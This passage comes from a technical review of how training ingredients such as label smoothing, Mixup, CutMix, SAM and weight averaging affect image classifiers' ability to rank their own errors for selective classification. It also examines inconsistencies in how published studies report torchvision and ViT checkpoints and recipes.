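| Several augmented copies of each image | 0.18 |

The three methods that soften labels add 0.71 points, about 15% of the total accuracy gain. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing makes confidence scores worse at ranking errors. If all three methods have this effect, a recipe without them might avoid it and keep most of the accuracy gain.

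The individual gains are uncertain. PyTorch's developers call the sequence an oversimplification of their actual search and warn that the gain from longer training is overstated because it depends on the earlier changes. A different order would give different gains. Most rows also show the best of three runs, and the gain from Mixup is about as large as the 0.10-point standard deviation between seeds that Wightman and colleagues found. PyTorch's developers don't report how well the models' uncertainty estimates separate errors from correct predictions.

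Shrinking test images to 232 pixels instead of 256 before cropping raises the final model's accuracy by 0.22 points without retraining. Two studies can therefore get different results from the same weights if they prepare the images differently.

### One name, several sets of weights

According to PyTorch's documentation, torchvision has offered both sets of ResNet-50 weights under the same model name since version 0.13. A paper that reports results for "torchvision's ResNet-50" may have used either set. The ResNet-50 that Cattelan and Silva tested has an accuracy of 80.84%, which matches the newer weights (80.86%) and is too high for the older ones.

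Galil and colleagues probably tested the older weights. They name torchvision 0.10 as their source, and PyTorch's documentation for version 0.11 still lists ResNet-50 at 76.13%. But they cannot have used only version 0.10, because their survey includes torchvision's ViTs, which first appeared in version 0.12 according to a copy of the release notes at Safety CLI. This probably doesn't affect ResNet-50, since the documentation for version 0.12 lists the same 76.13%.

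The accuracies in the two studies also indicate which other weights differ.

| Model | Survey of 523 models | Study of 84 models |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.59% | 71.61% |
| VGG19 | 72.38% | 72.38% |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 67.67% | 67.69% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88% | 72.16% |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 74.04% | 75.29% |

The two studies' figures for the first three models agree to within 0.02 points, so the studies almost certainly used the same weights. For MobileNetV3 Large, the gap is 1.25 points, about 20 times the standard deviation across Cattelan and Silva's random splits. Cattelan and Silva evidently tested a retrained version of this model, and probably of MobileNetV2 too. PyTorch retrained its most popular models with a recipe developed on ResNet-50 and reports an average gain of about three points. Combining the two studies by model name would therefore mix recipes for some models but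 not for others.

A single study can also mix training recipes. Cattelan and Silva tested five torchvision ResNets, and matching the models' accuracies to PyTorch's records shows that the recipe changes partway through the family. The last column gives NAURC with MSP, where lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | torchvision recipe | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | older | 0.200 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | older | 0.191 |
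| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | newer | 0.322 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9% | newer | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.3% | newer | 0.256 |

In the ResNets, the NAURC of MSP improves with depth within each recipe and gets much worse where the recipe changes, so these results do not show that MSP works worse in deeper networks. ShuffleNet V2 has the same pattern. Its two smallest models, which outside contributors supplied, have NAURCs of 0.219 and 0.198. Its two largest, which PyTorch trained with label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, have NAURCs of 0.286 and 0.282. These comparisons do not isolate the recipe, since the size of the network also changes. Testing both ResNet-50 checkpoints with the same confidence score would hold the architecture fixed and require no training.

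Vision transformers have the same problem. In Cattelan and Silva's results, torchvision's ViT-L/16 has an accuracy of 79.7% and a NAURC of 0.225. The ViT-L/16-384 that ranked first in Galil and colleagues' survey has an accuracy of 87.1% and a NAURC of 0.147. The two have the same basic architecture, but the second takes larger images and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For ViT-H/14, PyTorch lists two sets of weights from the same weakly supervised pretraining project, with accuracies of 88.6% and 85.7%. ConvNeXt-Tiny also has two recipes, with 300 epochs of training in timm and 600 in torchvision.

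Two libraries can contain the same weights. PyTorch copied its original weights for EfficientNet-B0 to B4 from timm. A survey that includes these weights from both libraries would count each training run twice.

### Rereading the seven ViT recipes

Galil and colleagues list the settings of seven ViT recipes, three of which produced models in the best group. The third of these uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Steiner and colleagues adapted the augmentation to the model and dataset, so their use of Mixup varies. DeiT III is a later, simplified version of DeiT. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. The entries below are from the original table.

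| Recipe | Best group | Pretraining | Batch size | Warm-up (epochs) | Dropout | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | yes | ImageNet-21k | 4,096 | 3.4 | yes | 0.1 | no | no |
| Steiner and colleagues | yes | ImageNet-21k | 4,096 | 3.4 | yes | 0.1 | varies | no |
| SAM | yes | none | 4,096 | 3.4 | yes | 0.1 | no | no |
| DeiT | no | none | 1,024 | 5 | no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
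| DeiT III | no | none | 2,048 | 5 | no | no | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| DeiT III, pretrained | no | ImageNet-21k | 2,048 | 5 | no | 0.1 | no | 1.0 |
| torchvision | no | none | 512 | 30 | no | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Galil and colleagues rule out pretraining because the SAM recipe did not use it, and advanced augmentation because the original ViT and SAM recipes used little of it. They also rule out the optimiser, since both groups include recipes that use AdamW. The only possible cause they name is the batch size, the number of images the network processes before updating its weights, but they doubt that doubling it could explain such a large difference.

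But three other columns also separate the groups perfectly. The best recipes all use dropout, leave out CutMix and have a short warm-up, while the other four do the opposite on all three. Because these settings always change together, the table cannot show which of them matters, or whether they matter only in combination.

Batch size is the weakest of the four candidates, because the torchvision entry is wrong. The 512 in PyTorch's command for ViT-B/16 is the number of images per GPU, and the command uses eight GPUs, so the total batch size is 4,096. PyTorch trained the released weights on 64 GPUs with 64 images each, which also makes 4,096, the same as in the best recipes. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 had batches of 4,096 too, and only ViT-L/16 had smaller ones, of 1,024. In Cattelan and Silva's results, the NAURC is 0.228 for ViT-B/32, 0.245 for ViT-L/32 and 0.225 for ViT-L/16, compared with 0.157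 for a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM. A batch size of 4,096 is therefore not enough to put a model in the best group, though it could still help in combination with something else.

One column also cannot describe all of torchvision's ViTs. Apart from batch size, its entries match PyTorch's command for ViT-B/16, but ViT-L/16 trained for 600 epochs instead of 300, with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.003 and 5 warm-up epochs instead of 30.

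The warm-up entries also look doubtful. The SAM recipe is listed with 3.4 warm-up epochs, the same as the two recipes that pretrain on ImageNet-21k, although an ImageNet-21k epoch contains roughly ten times as many images as an ImageNet epoch. The fractional value suggests that someone converted a fixed number of updates into ImageNet-21k epochs. If the SAM recipe used the same number of updates on ImageNet, its warm-up would last more than 30 epochs, about as long as torchvision's, and warm-up length would no longer separate the groups.

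Dropout and CutMix remain, but with so few recipes, their match with the division into best and other recipes is quite possibly a coincidence. If a coin flip decided whether each of the seven recipes used an ingredient, the result would match that division, in one direction or the other, once in 64 times. The original table has about twenty rows, so chance alone would produce about a third of a match on average. The real average is probably higher because researchers copy settings from one another. Xia and colleagues point to a single Google repository when they discuss the code of the three best recipes, so those recipes may share details that are missing from the table, such as how the code sets the starting weights or prepares the images.

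Two recipes missing from the table could help narrow down the causes. According to Galil and colleagues, ViTs trained with the ImageNet-21k method that includes distillation also belong to the best group, but ViTs with weakly supervised pretraining do not. If the distillation recipe uses CutMix, for example, then good performance does not require leaving CutMix out. A direct test would train one ViT four times, with dropout only, CutMix only, both, or neither, and keep everything else fixed.

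### The pretraining pairs

To test the effect of pretraining, Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of DeiT III models. In each pair, one model was trained on ImageNet alone and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They write that the two models in a pair have the same architecture and training apart from the pretraining, but their table contradicts this.

| Setting | ImageNet alone | With pretraining |
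|---|---|---|
| Loss | binary cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Mixup | 0.8 | none |
| Random resized cropping | yes | no |
| Repeated augmentation | yes | no |

Repeated augmentation means training on several differently augmented copies of the same image. The pretrained models also went through a final fine-tuning stage, a normal part of pretraining, at a tenth of the initial learning rate.

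On average, the pretrained models had an AUROC 0.16 points higher on a scale of 100, and their ECE was better by 0.01. Galil and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone does not explain the best ViTs, but they measured the combined effect of pretraining and the other five changes. The benefit of pretraining alone could be larger than 0.16 points if label smoothing lowered the AUROC of the pretrained models, and smaller or even negative if Mixup lowered the AUROC of the others.

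The change of loss affects the meaning of MSP. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the softmax probabilities directly. Binary cross-entropy treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question and converts each logit $z_k$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$. These probabilities need not add up to 1. Computing MSP from such a network applies a softmax that was not used in training. If an input has logits of 3 for two classes, each has a probability of 0.95 under binary cross-entropy, but the MSP is at most 0.5. MSP can therefore suit one model in a pair better than the other, regardless of the effect of pretraining.

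### Did the best ViTs use label smoothing?

Galil and colleagues list label smoothing of 0.1 for the three best recipes. Xia and colleagues checked the original papers and public code and found no confirmation for any of the three. This disagreement affects what we can learn about label smoothing from the seven recipes.

If the table is right, six of the seven recipes used label smoothing, including all the best ones, so label smoothing cannot explain the difference between the groups. The best models might still have been better without it. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing degraded selective classification in a small ViT trained with SAM and dropout but without Mixup or CutMix, which is close to the SAM recipe in the table.

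If the three best recipes did not use label smoothing, then the original ViT and SAM recipes trained on unsoftened labels, while all four of the other recipes softened labels through label smoothing, Mixup, CutMix or a combination of them. Soft labels would then be a leading explanation for the gap, with two complications. The recipe of Steiner and colleagues used Mixup in some settings, and DeiT III without pretraining used both Mixup and CutMix but not label smoothing.

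If a paper doesn't mention label smoothing, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't used, as the EfficientNet papers show. Its absence from the code is stronger evidence, because Xia and colleagues found EfficientNet's label smoothing there. But public code does not always include every stage of the original training. It is also unclear from the table whether the label smoothing value of 0.1 applies to pretraining or to the later fine-tuning on ImageNet, and smoothing at these two stages could affect the final confidence scores differently.

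Xia and colleagues found that rescaling each input's logits by their overall size repairs much of the damage from label smoothing. When Cattelan and Silva applied such a correction before computing MSP, the NAURC of torchvision's ViT-L/16, which was trained with label smoothing, fell from 0.225 to 0.166. For ViT-L/16-384 and the ViT-B/16 trained with SAM, it changed by less than 0.001. This is indirect evidence that these two models were trained without label smoothing, but other parts of a recipe could also determine whether the correction helps.

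The released weights allow a more direct check for label smoothing. With smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is about 0.90, so a network that fits its targets well should give clear images an MSP near 0.90. Without smoothing, the target is 1, and many predictions should have an MSP above 0.99. Mixup and CutMix would make the result harder to interpret, but according to the table neither the original ViT nor the SAM recipe used them. The original training configurations would settle the question.

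### Better records

Torchvision now makes checkpoints easier to identify by giving each set of weights for a model its own identifier, such as IMAGENET1K_V2 for the newer ResNet-50. According to PyTorch, it also stores the accuracy, a link to the recipe and the correct way to prepare the images. A study that reports this identifier avoids confusion between the two ResNet-50s, provided the linked recipe is accurate.

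Even an accurate recipe doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examined the model cards (the description pages that accompany released models) of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 200 models, 65% of the cards listed training settings such as the learning rate, 56% listed a fixed random seed, and three cards (1.5%) reported results from more than one training run. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 34% of the cards listed the settings and none reported several runs. These figures may not apply to image classifiers, but timm and torchvision also mostly provide one checkpoint per recipe.

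Choi and colleagues treat a checkpoint as one random draw from its training recipe. To see how much the draws differ, they ran each of 36 language-model recipes 59 times. One recipe produces a model that detects made-up answers. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. The average score lay between the two groups, where there were almost no runs.

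They propose adding a "recipe card" to each model card. It would state the required performance, the number of runs including discarded ones, how many runs fell short, and an upper limit on the failure rate. A useful limit requires many runs. If a recipe fails with probability $q$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 5%, this chance first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, so it takes 59 straight successes to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence. Most released checkpoints represent only one successful run, which at the same confidence level is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

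The required performance on a recipe card can be any score, such as a minimum coverage at 95% selective accuracy. For ImageNet classifiers, 59 training runs per recipe would be very expensive, but even three to five would show whether two recipes differ by more than the variation between seeds.

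## Experiments that change one ingredient of training

Records of released models show how two recipes differ, but not which difference affects the results. To test this, researchers train the same network several times on the same data and schedule, changing only one ingredient. If the results differ by more than the variation between seeds, the ingredient caused the difference, at least within that recipe. Every variant needs its own training run, so most of these experiments use small datasets or short, simple recipes.

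### Label smoothing on ImageNet and Cityscapes

Xia and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on label smoothing. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet. They also trained DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes from Cityscapes.

| Network | Data | Length of training | Optimiser | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 120 epochs | SGD | cropping, flipping |
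| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet | 300 epochs | AdamW with SAM | cropping, flipping |
| DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes | 30,000 updates | SGD | cropping, flipping, colour changes |

For each network, the experiments varied only the label-smoothing strength $\alpha$. On ImageNet it was 0 (ordinary cross-entropy), 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The experiments left out Mixup and CutMix because both also change the labels. A ViT trained only on ImageNet usually needs such augmentation to reach decent accuracy, so its training used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead. The paper describes all the networks as trained from scratch, but the ResNet-101 backbone of DeepLabV3+ started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

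They tested the classifiers on 40,000 ImageNet validation images and the segmentation network on 400 street scenes, using the same 5,000 random pixels per scene for every model. With MSP as the confidence score, the risk-coverage curves of the smoothed and ordinary networks cross. Smoothing slightly lowers the error rate at high coverage, but as coverage falls, the smoothed networks soon become worse than the ordinary ones, and a larger $\alpha$ increases the harm.

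The effect is greatest where an operator tolerates few errors. With a 1% error limit on ImageNet, the smoothed networks have almost no coverage. At 1% coverage, a classifier answers 400 of the 40,000 images, so five confident mistakes are enough to exceed the limit.

In one street scene, the ordinary network and the smoothed one both label part of a sidewalk as road. The ordinary network ranks those pixels as uncertain, while the smoothed network is extremely confident about them. A driving system that hands over control only when it is uncertain would miss the smoothed network's error.

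The effect doesn't depend on MSP alone. Smoothing did similar damage when Xia and colleagues ranked predictions by entropy or by the length of the probability vector. They also found it in smaller experiments:

- A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 became worse at abstaining, and here smoothing did not even improve accuracy.
- A network for classifying film reviews made fewer errors at full coverage but had a worse AURC.
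- Small networks on two tables of customer data had nearly the same accuracy with and without smoothing, but a worse AURC with it.

The film-review and customer-data tests used a very high $\alpha$ of 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3 when there are two classes. The effect on the customer data was still weaker than on images, and Xia and colleagues warn that these curves are based on few errors and could change with another training run.

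The ImageNet curves also appear to come from one run per setting. However, Xia and colleagues retrained their models with new seeds and data splits for the final version of the paper, and they say the results may differ slightly from earlier versions. The effect has the same direction across networks and tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How smoothing can disturb the ranking

The smoothed targets alone do not explain why smoothing harms the ranking. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an image. Smoothing replaces it with the target $(1-\alpha)q_k+\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a true probability of 0.95 becomes a target of 0.8551, and 0.40 becomes 0.3601. Because this change preserves the order of the probabilities, a network that matched the smoothed targets on every image would rank its predictions in the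 same order as one that matched the true probabilities.

Real networks fit some images better than others. To see why this matters, Xia and colleagues compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to each logit $z_k$. If $p_k$ is the network's softmax probability for class $k$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ordinary}}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-q_k,\qquad
\frac{\partial L_{\text{smoothed}}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\left[(1-\alpha)q_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}\right].$$

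A positive gradient means that training lowers the logit, and a negative one means that training raises it. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the part that smoothing adds, $\alpha q_k-\alpha/K$. For the predicted class, which has the largest logit, $q_k$ is the probability that the prediction is correct, or $1-P_{\text{error}}$. Smoothing therefore adds

$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

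to the gradient on the largest logit. The term $-\alpha/K$ is the same for every class and has no effect on the softmax, which stays the same when all logits move by an equal amount. The rest pushes the largest logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be correct.

For example, suppose a network has an MSP of 0.8 on two images, but its prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong on one and a 60% chance on the other. The network is underconfident on the first image and overconfident on the second. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the gradients on the largest logit are:

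| | 5% chance of error | 60% chance of error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.150 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| With label smoothing | −0.055 | 0.440 | 0.495 |
| Added by smoothing | 0.095 | 0.040 | −0.055 |

Label smoothing pushes down the likely-correct prediction more than twice as hard as the likely-wrong one. This makes it harder for training to separate the two predictions, which currently have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP).

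The table also shows that, even with smoothing, the total gradient lowers the confidence of the likely-wrong prediction more than the other's. Smoothing only reduces this difference by a fraction $\alpha$, here 10%. The formula explains the direction of the effect, but a 10% reduction does not by itself explain why coverage at a 1% error limit almost disappears.

The derivation also assumes that the training labels give the true class probabilities, whereas an ImageNet photograph normally has a single label. Xia and colleagues repeat the calculation for single labels. Smoothing then adds 0.0999 to the gradient on the largest logit when the prediction matches the label and −0.0001 when it doesn't. The imbalance remains, but it now depends on whether the network classifies its training images correctly. Whether it carries over to new images has to be measured, since each update changes weights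 that affect all images.

Xia and colleagues looked for the imbalance on test images by comparing correct and wrong predictions with similar MSP. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the largest logits were about equal for correct and wrong predictions. In the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, they were higher for wrong predictions, as the derivation predicts. The pattern was less obvious in ViT-S/16 and DeepLabV3+, but clear among their confident predictions. The largest logit thus contains information about errors that MSP does not, which is why rescaling the logits can undo much of the damage, as the next section explains.

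The derivation and this measurement together make a good case that unequal suppression contributes to the problem, but they don't show how much of the damage it causes. Smoothing did more harm on a test set that included drawings, which the networks had not learned to classify well, and this gives some further support to the idea that uneven fit is responsible. Xia and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak on the customer data because networks fit such simple data more evenly, but they did not test this separately.

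Negative smoothing, which reverses the sign of $\alpha$, would be a useful test because it should push likely-correct predictions up, but Xia and colleagues could not get stable training runs with it. With $\alpha=-0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 1.0999 and every other target is −0.0001. No softmax output can match these values, so the loss has no minimum.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, take a different route to removing the imbalance. They show that label smoothing adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to $\alpha$ times the gap between the true class's logit and the average logit:

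$$\alpha\left(z_{\text{true}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}z_k\right)=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k<z_{\text{true}}}(z_{\text{true}}-z_k)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k>z_{\text{true}}}(z_{\text{true}}-z_k).$$

If the network is right, the true class has the largest logit and the last sum is zero. If it is wrong, the last sum is negative, and the network can lower its loss by moving the wrong classes' logits even further above the true class's. The proposed replacement, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit instead of the true class's, so it lowers the top logit equally whether the prediction is right or wrong.

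They tested the parts separately on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, without Mixup or CutMix.

| Addition to the ordinary loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.21% |
| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Only the part for logits below the true one | 75.98% |
| Only the part for logits above the true one | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

The part of label smoothing that rewards confident mistakes lowers accuracy, so the accuracy gain must come from the other part. The differences among label smoothing, its useful part and MaxSup are small and could be partly due to chance. All of these figures were measured at full coverage, so they don't show whether MaxSup avoids label smoothing's damage to abstention. The gradient analysis is a good reason to test that.

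### Mixup and other methods meant to improve calibration

Before the work of Xia and colleagues, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, had already found that label smoothing harms the ranking of errors. They tested a single smoothing strength, 0.05, as part of a wider study of training methods that improve calibration. The other methods were:

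- Mixup, with the same setting of 0.2 as in torchvision's newer ResNet-50 recipe.
- Focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.
- CS-KD, a form of self-distillation that encourages a network to make similar predictions for different images of the same class.
- An L1 penalty, which discourages large logits.

They trained four architectures for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting. The table gives the mean results for two of the architectures, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

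| Training method | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10: AUROC | AURC | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100: AUROC | AURC | WideResNet, CIFAR-100: AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 9.9 | 0.850 | 93.9 | 0.878 | 52.0 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 15.1 | 0.840 | 95.0 | 0.875 | 50.5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 24.5 | 0.829 | 111.2 | 0.868 | 58.3 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 10.7 | 0.842 | 96.6 | 0.869 | 54.5 |
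| CS-KD | 0.859 | 18.0 | 0.840 | 100.7 | 0.870 | 58.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 14.2 | 0.827 | 119.5 | 0.862 | 61.6 |

Label smoothing was the most harmful method on CIFAR-10. It lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 percentage points on all four architectures, far more than the variation between runs. Lower accuracy cannot explain the drop, because label smoothing and Mixup both made ResNet-110 slightly more accurate while making it worse at ranking its errors. The difference between AURC and E-AURC implies that its error rate was about 6.3% with ordinary training, 6.2% with label smoothing and 5.8% with Mixup.

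Mixup's effect is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC by about 2 to 4 points and worsened AURC for all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, it improved AURC for three of the four. For the WideResNet, the implied error rate fell from about 20% to 19% while AUROC also fell slightly, so the AURC improvement came from higher accuracy.

A third metric is the share of errors a classifier accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of its correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, this share is 45.0% for the ordinary ResNet-110, 44.8% with label smoothing and 41.2% with Mixup. Neither method does harm at this permissive threshold, and Mixup may even help. The large drops in AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where confident errors outrank many correct predictions. This matches the crossing curves that Xia and colleagues found on ImageNet.

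Earlier work had shown that all the methods improve calibration, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed this. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, Mixup reduced the expected calibration error from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. Zhu and colleagues observed that Mixup and label smoothing lower the confidence of correct predictions. An overconfident network becomes better calibrated when its average confidence falls, but if its correct predictions lose too much confidence, their confidence scores overlap with those of the errors.

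On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found similar negative effects with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

### Softer labels and blended images

Mixup changes both the image and its label, so these results do not show which change does the harm. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same four researchers, provides some evidence. It repeats the Mixup comparison and adds RegMixup, which trains on the original images with their ordinary labels as well as on blended ones. RegMixup's blends are usually close to half and half. The results below are for ResNet-110, averaged over three runs, with AURC again multiplied by 1,000.

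| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | RegMixup | 95.1% | 0.894 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 73.3% | 0.849 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 75.1% | 0.846 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | RegMixup | 76.2% | 0.848 | 75.8 |

RegMixup improved AURC in all six combinations of three architectures and two datasets, but AUROC fell in five of them, so its benefit comes mostly from higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it harms the ranking much less than Mixup does, perhaps because the network is still trained on every original image with its full label. The accuracy curves of both methods cross those of the ordinary networks as the share of rejected inputs changes, so the best choice again depends on the operator's coverage.

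OpenMix itself blends each training image with an unrelated image that belongs to none of the known classes. The label is split between the known class and an extra "reject" class. The researchers also tried spreading the unrelated image's share of the label evenly over the known classes, much as label smoothing does. The method of blending was the same, but for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 the change of label made a large difference:

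| Share of the label for the unrelated image | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unrelated images | 94.3% | 0.901 | 9.5 |
| Spread evenly over the known classes | 93.8% | 0.871 | 12.4 |
| Given to the reject class | 95.0% | 0.921 | 6.3 |

Blending images is thus not harmful in itself. The labels matter more here, because they affect how the network learns to treat uncertain images. A soft label can even help if it assigns the spare probability to a separate class instead of the known ones.

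There is much less controlled evidence on CutMix. Pasting in part of the unrelated image, as in CutMix, instead of overlaying it raised OpenMix's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.935, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.7% and AURC was slightly worse, at 6.7. This result may not apply to ordinary CutMix, which combines two images of known classes and has no reject class. CutMix was one of the ingredients that distinguished the best ViT recipes from the others in the previous section, but these experiments do not settle what role it played.

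### Distillation

CS-KD has little in common with ordinary distillation apart from the name, so its results don't necessarily contradict the survey by Galil and colleagues, in which distillation improved AUROC in almost every matched pair. In ordinary distillation, the teacher's predictions can give an ambiguous image a less certain target than a clear one. CS-KD instead pulls the predictions for different images of a class towards each other. If one image is easy and the other hard, this could remove the difference between their predictions that a confidence score depends on.

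The matched pairs therefore remain the main evidence that ordinary distillation helps image classifiers decide when to abstain. A controlled comparison would train the same student several times with a teacher and several times without one.

*Distilling What Matters* (2026) varies the distillation loss used to train small GPT-2 students, whose next-token accuracy was between 43% and 47%. Calibration error rose with the students' average confidence. Selective risk changed monotonically with coverage for every loss, so confidence was useful for abstention in all the students, but a monotonic curve doesn't show which student ranks its errors best.

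### Sharpness-aware training, weight averaging and length

Some ingredients improve both accuracy and ranking. Zhu and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA). At each update, SAM finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then computes the gradient for the update at the changed weights. SWA averages the weights from several points late in training.

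Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) each raised AUROC and lowered AURC on all four architectures and both CIFAR datasets. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.864 with SAM, 0.869 with SWA and 0.872 with both. AURC, multiplied by 1,000, fell from 93.9 to 78.4 with SAM, 71.9 with SWA and 69.5 with both.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that small changes to the weights rarely change a prediction with a large margin over the other classes. Training that makes correct predictions stable might also separate them from errors. This intuition is plausible but unproven. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) adds a theoretical argument based on PAC-Bayes bounds, which relate a model's error on new data to its error on training data.

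Neither comparison is perfectly controlled. SAM calculates two gradients per update, so it uses about twice as much computation over the same number of epochs. The SWA runs used a different learning-rate schedule, which could account for some of the gain.

Still, the SAM results suggest that SAM may have helped one of the three best ViT recipes in Galil and colleagues' survey, though the other two did well without it. Xia and colleagues' ViT experiment also shows that SAM does not prevent the harm from label smoothing, since all their ViTs were trained with SAM and those that also used label smoothing were still worse at low coverage.

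The evidence on training length is weaker. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell late in training while test accuracy kept rising. They call this "reliable overfitting" and also found it with other networks and datasets. Stopping early would avoid the drop in AUROC but lower accuracy considerably. The decline largely disappeared with SAM and SWA.

This suggests that long recipes, such as torchvision's 600 epochs, could make ranking worse. But Zhu and colleagues followed networks through a single schedule, in which the learning rate dropped at epochs 80, 130 and 170. An early checkpoint has had both less training and a higher learning rate than a late one. Isolating the effect of training length would require training separate networks for, say, 100, 300 and 600 epochs, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.

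### Ingredients in combination

An ingredient's effect can depend on the rest of the recipe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, tested five ingredients alone and in many combinations, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times for each. The ingredients were SAM, SWA, RegMixup, a ranking loss and a cosine classifier. The ranking loss encourages higher confidence on images that the network has classified correctly more often during training. The cosine classifier computes its logits only from the angle between an image's features and each class's weights.

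| Ingredients | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 0.870 | 69.4 |
| SAM | 76.6% | 0.877 | 63.0 |
| SWA | 77.7% | 0.886 | 55.9 |
| SAM and SWA | 77.8% | 0.886 | 55.0 |
| Ranking loss | 76.4% | 0.881 | 62.8 |
| Ranking loss and SWA | 77.6% | 0.882 | 56.9 |
| RegMixup | 77.0% | 0.877 | 63.1 |
| Ranking loss and RegMixup | 78.4% | 0.890 | 52.9 |
| All five | 80.5% | 0.887 | 45.8 |

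The gains are not additive. SAM lowers AURC by 6.5 on its own but by only 0.8 when the network already uses SWA. The ranking loss lowers it by 6.7 on its own but not at all when added to SWA. The ranking loss seems to help more with RegMixup than on its own, although the RegMixup runs varied a lot.

Li and colleagues attribute the success of the full recipe to the synergy of its parts. The table supports this for AURC but not for ranking, because the ranking loss and RegMixup together have a slightly higher AUROC than all five ingredients. The full recipe has the best AURC because it is also the most accurate.

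The effect of a recipe also depends on the architecture, and one developed on convolutional networks can make a transformer's ranking worse. On CIFAR-10, the full recipe raised the AUROC of ResNet-18 from 0.922 to 0.951. For DeiT-B, a vision transformer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, it lowered AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944, although SAM alone raised it to 0.969.

Later recipes make the effect of a single ingredient harder to trace. The SURE+ recipe in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* replaces SAM with a variant, switches to another form of weight averaging and adds a further loss on augmented images. Comparing SURE with SURE+ therefore measures only the combined effect of these changes.

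These interactions limit how far the label-smoothing results apply to released models. Xia and colleagues deliberately used simple recipes, while many released checkpoints combine smoothing with Mixup, CutMix and much longer training. Smoothing might do less additional harm when Mixup has already softened the labels, or each might worsen the other's effect. The networks in these experiments are also often less accurate than current ones. The ResNet-18 that Zhu and colleagues trained on ImageNet classified 70.2% of images correctly, compared with 80.9% for torchvision's newer ResNet-50.

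Testing label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix in every combination would take eight training runs per seed, or 24 runs with three seeds. At 600 epochs each, these runs would take a lot of compute, but a shorter schedule could show whether the effects are additive. For label smoothing alone, Xia and colleagues have released their most important checkpoints, which other researchers can use to test a new confidence score on networks whose recipes differ only in $\alpha$.

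## Experiments that change only the confidence score

Testing a new confidence score requires no new training runs, unlike testing a change to the training recipe. A researcher can compute a trained checkpoint's logits once and rank its predictions by several scores. The model and its predictions are the same for every score, so differences in accuracy, architecture or training recipe cannot explain why one score gives a lower selective risk than another.

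Many scores have a setting that researchers tune on labelled images held out from training before comparing the scores on other images. If a tuned score does no better than MSP on the tuning images, the user can keep MSP.

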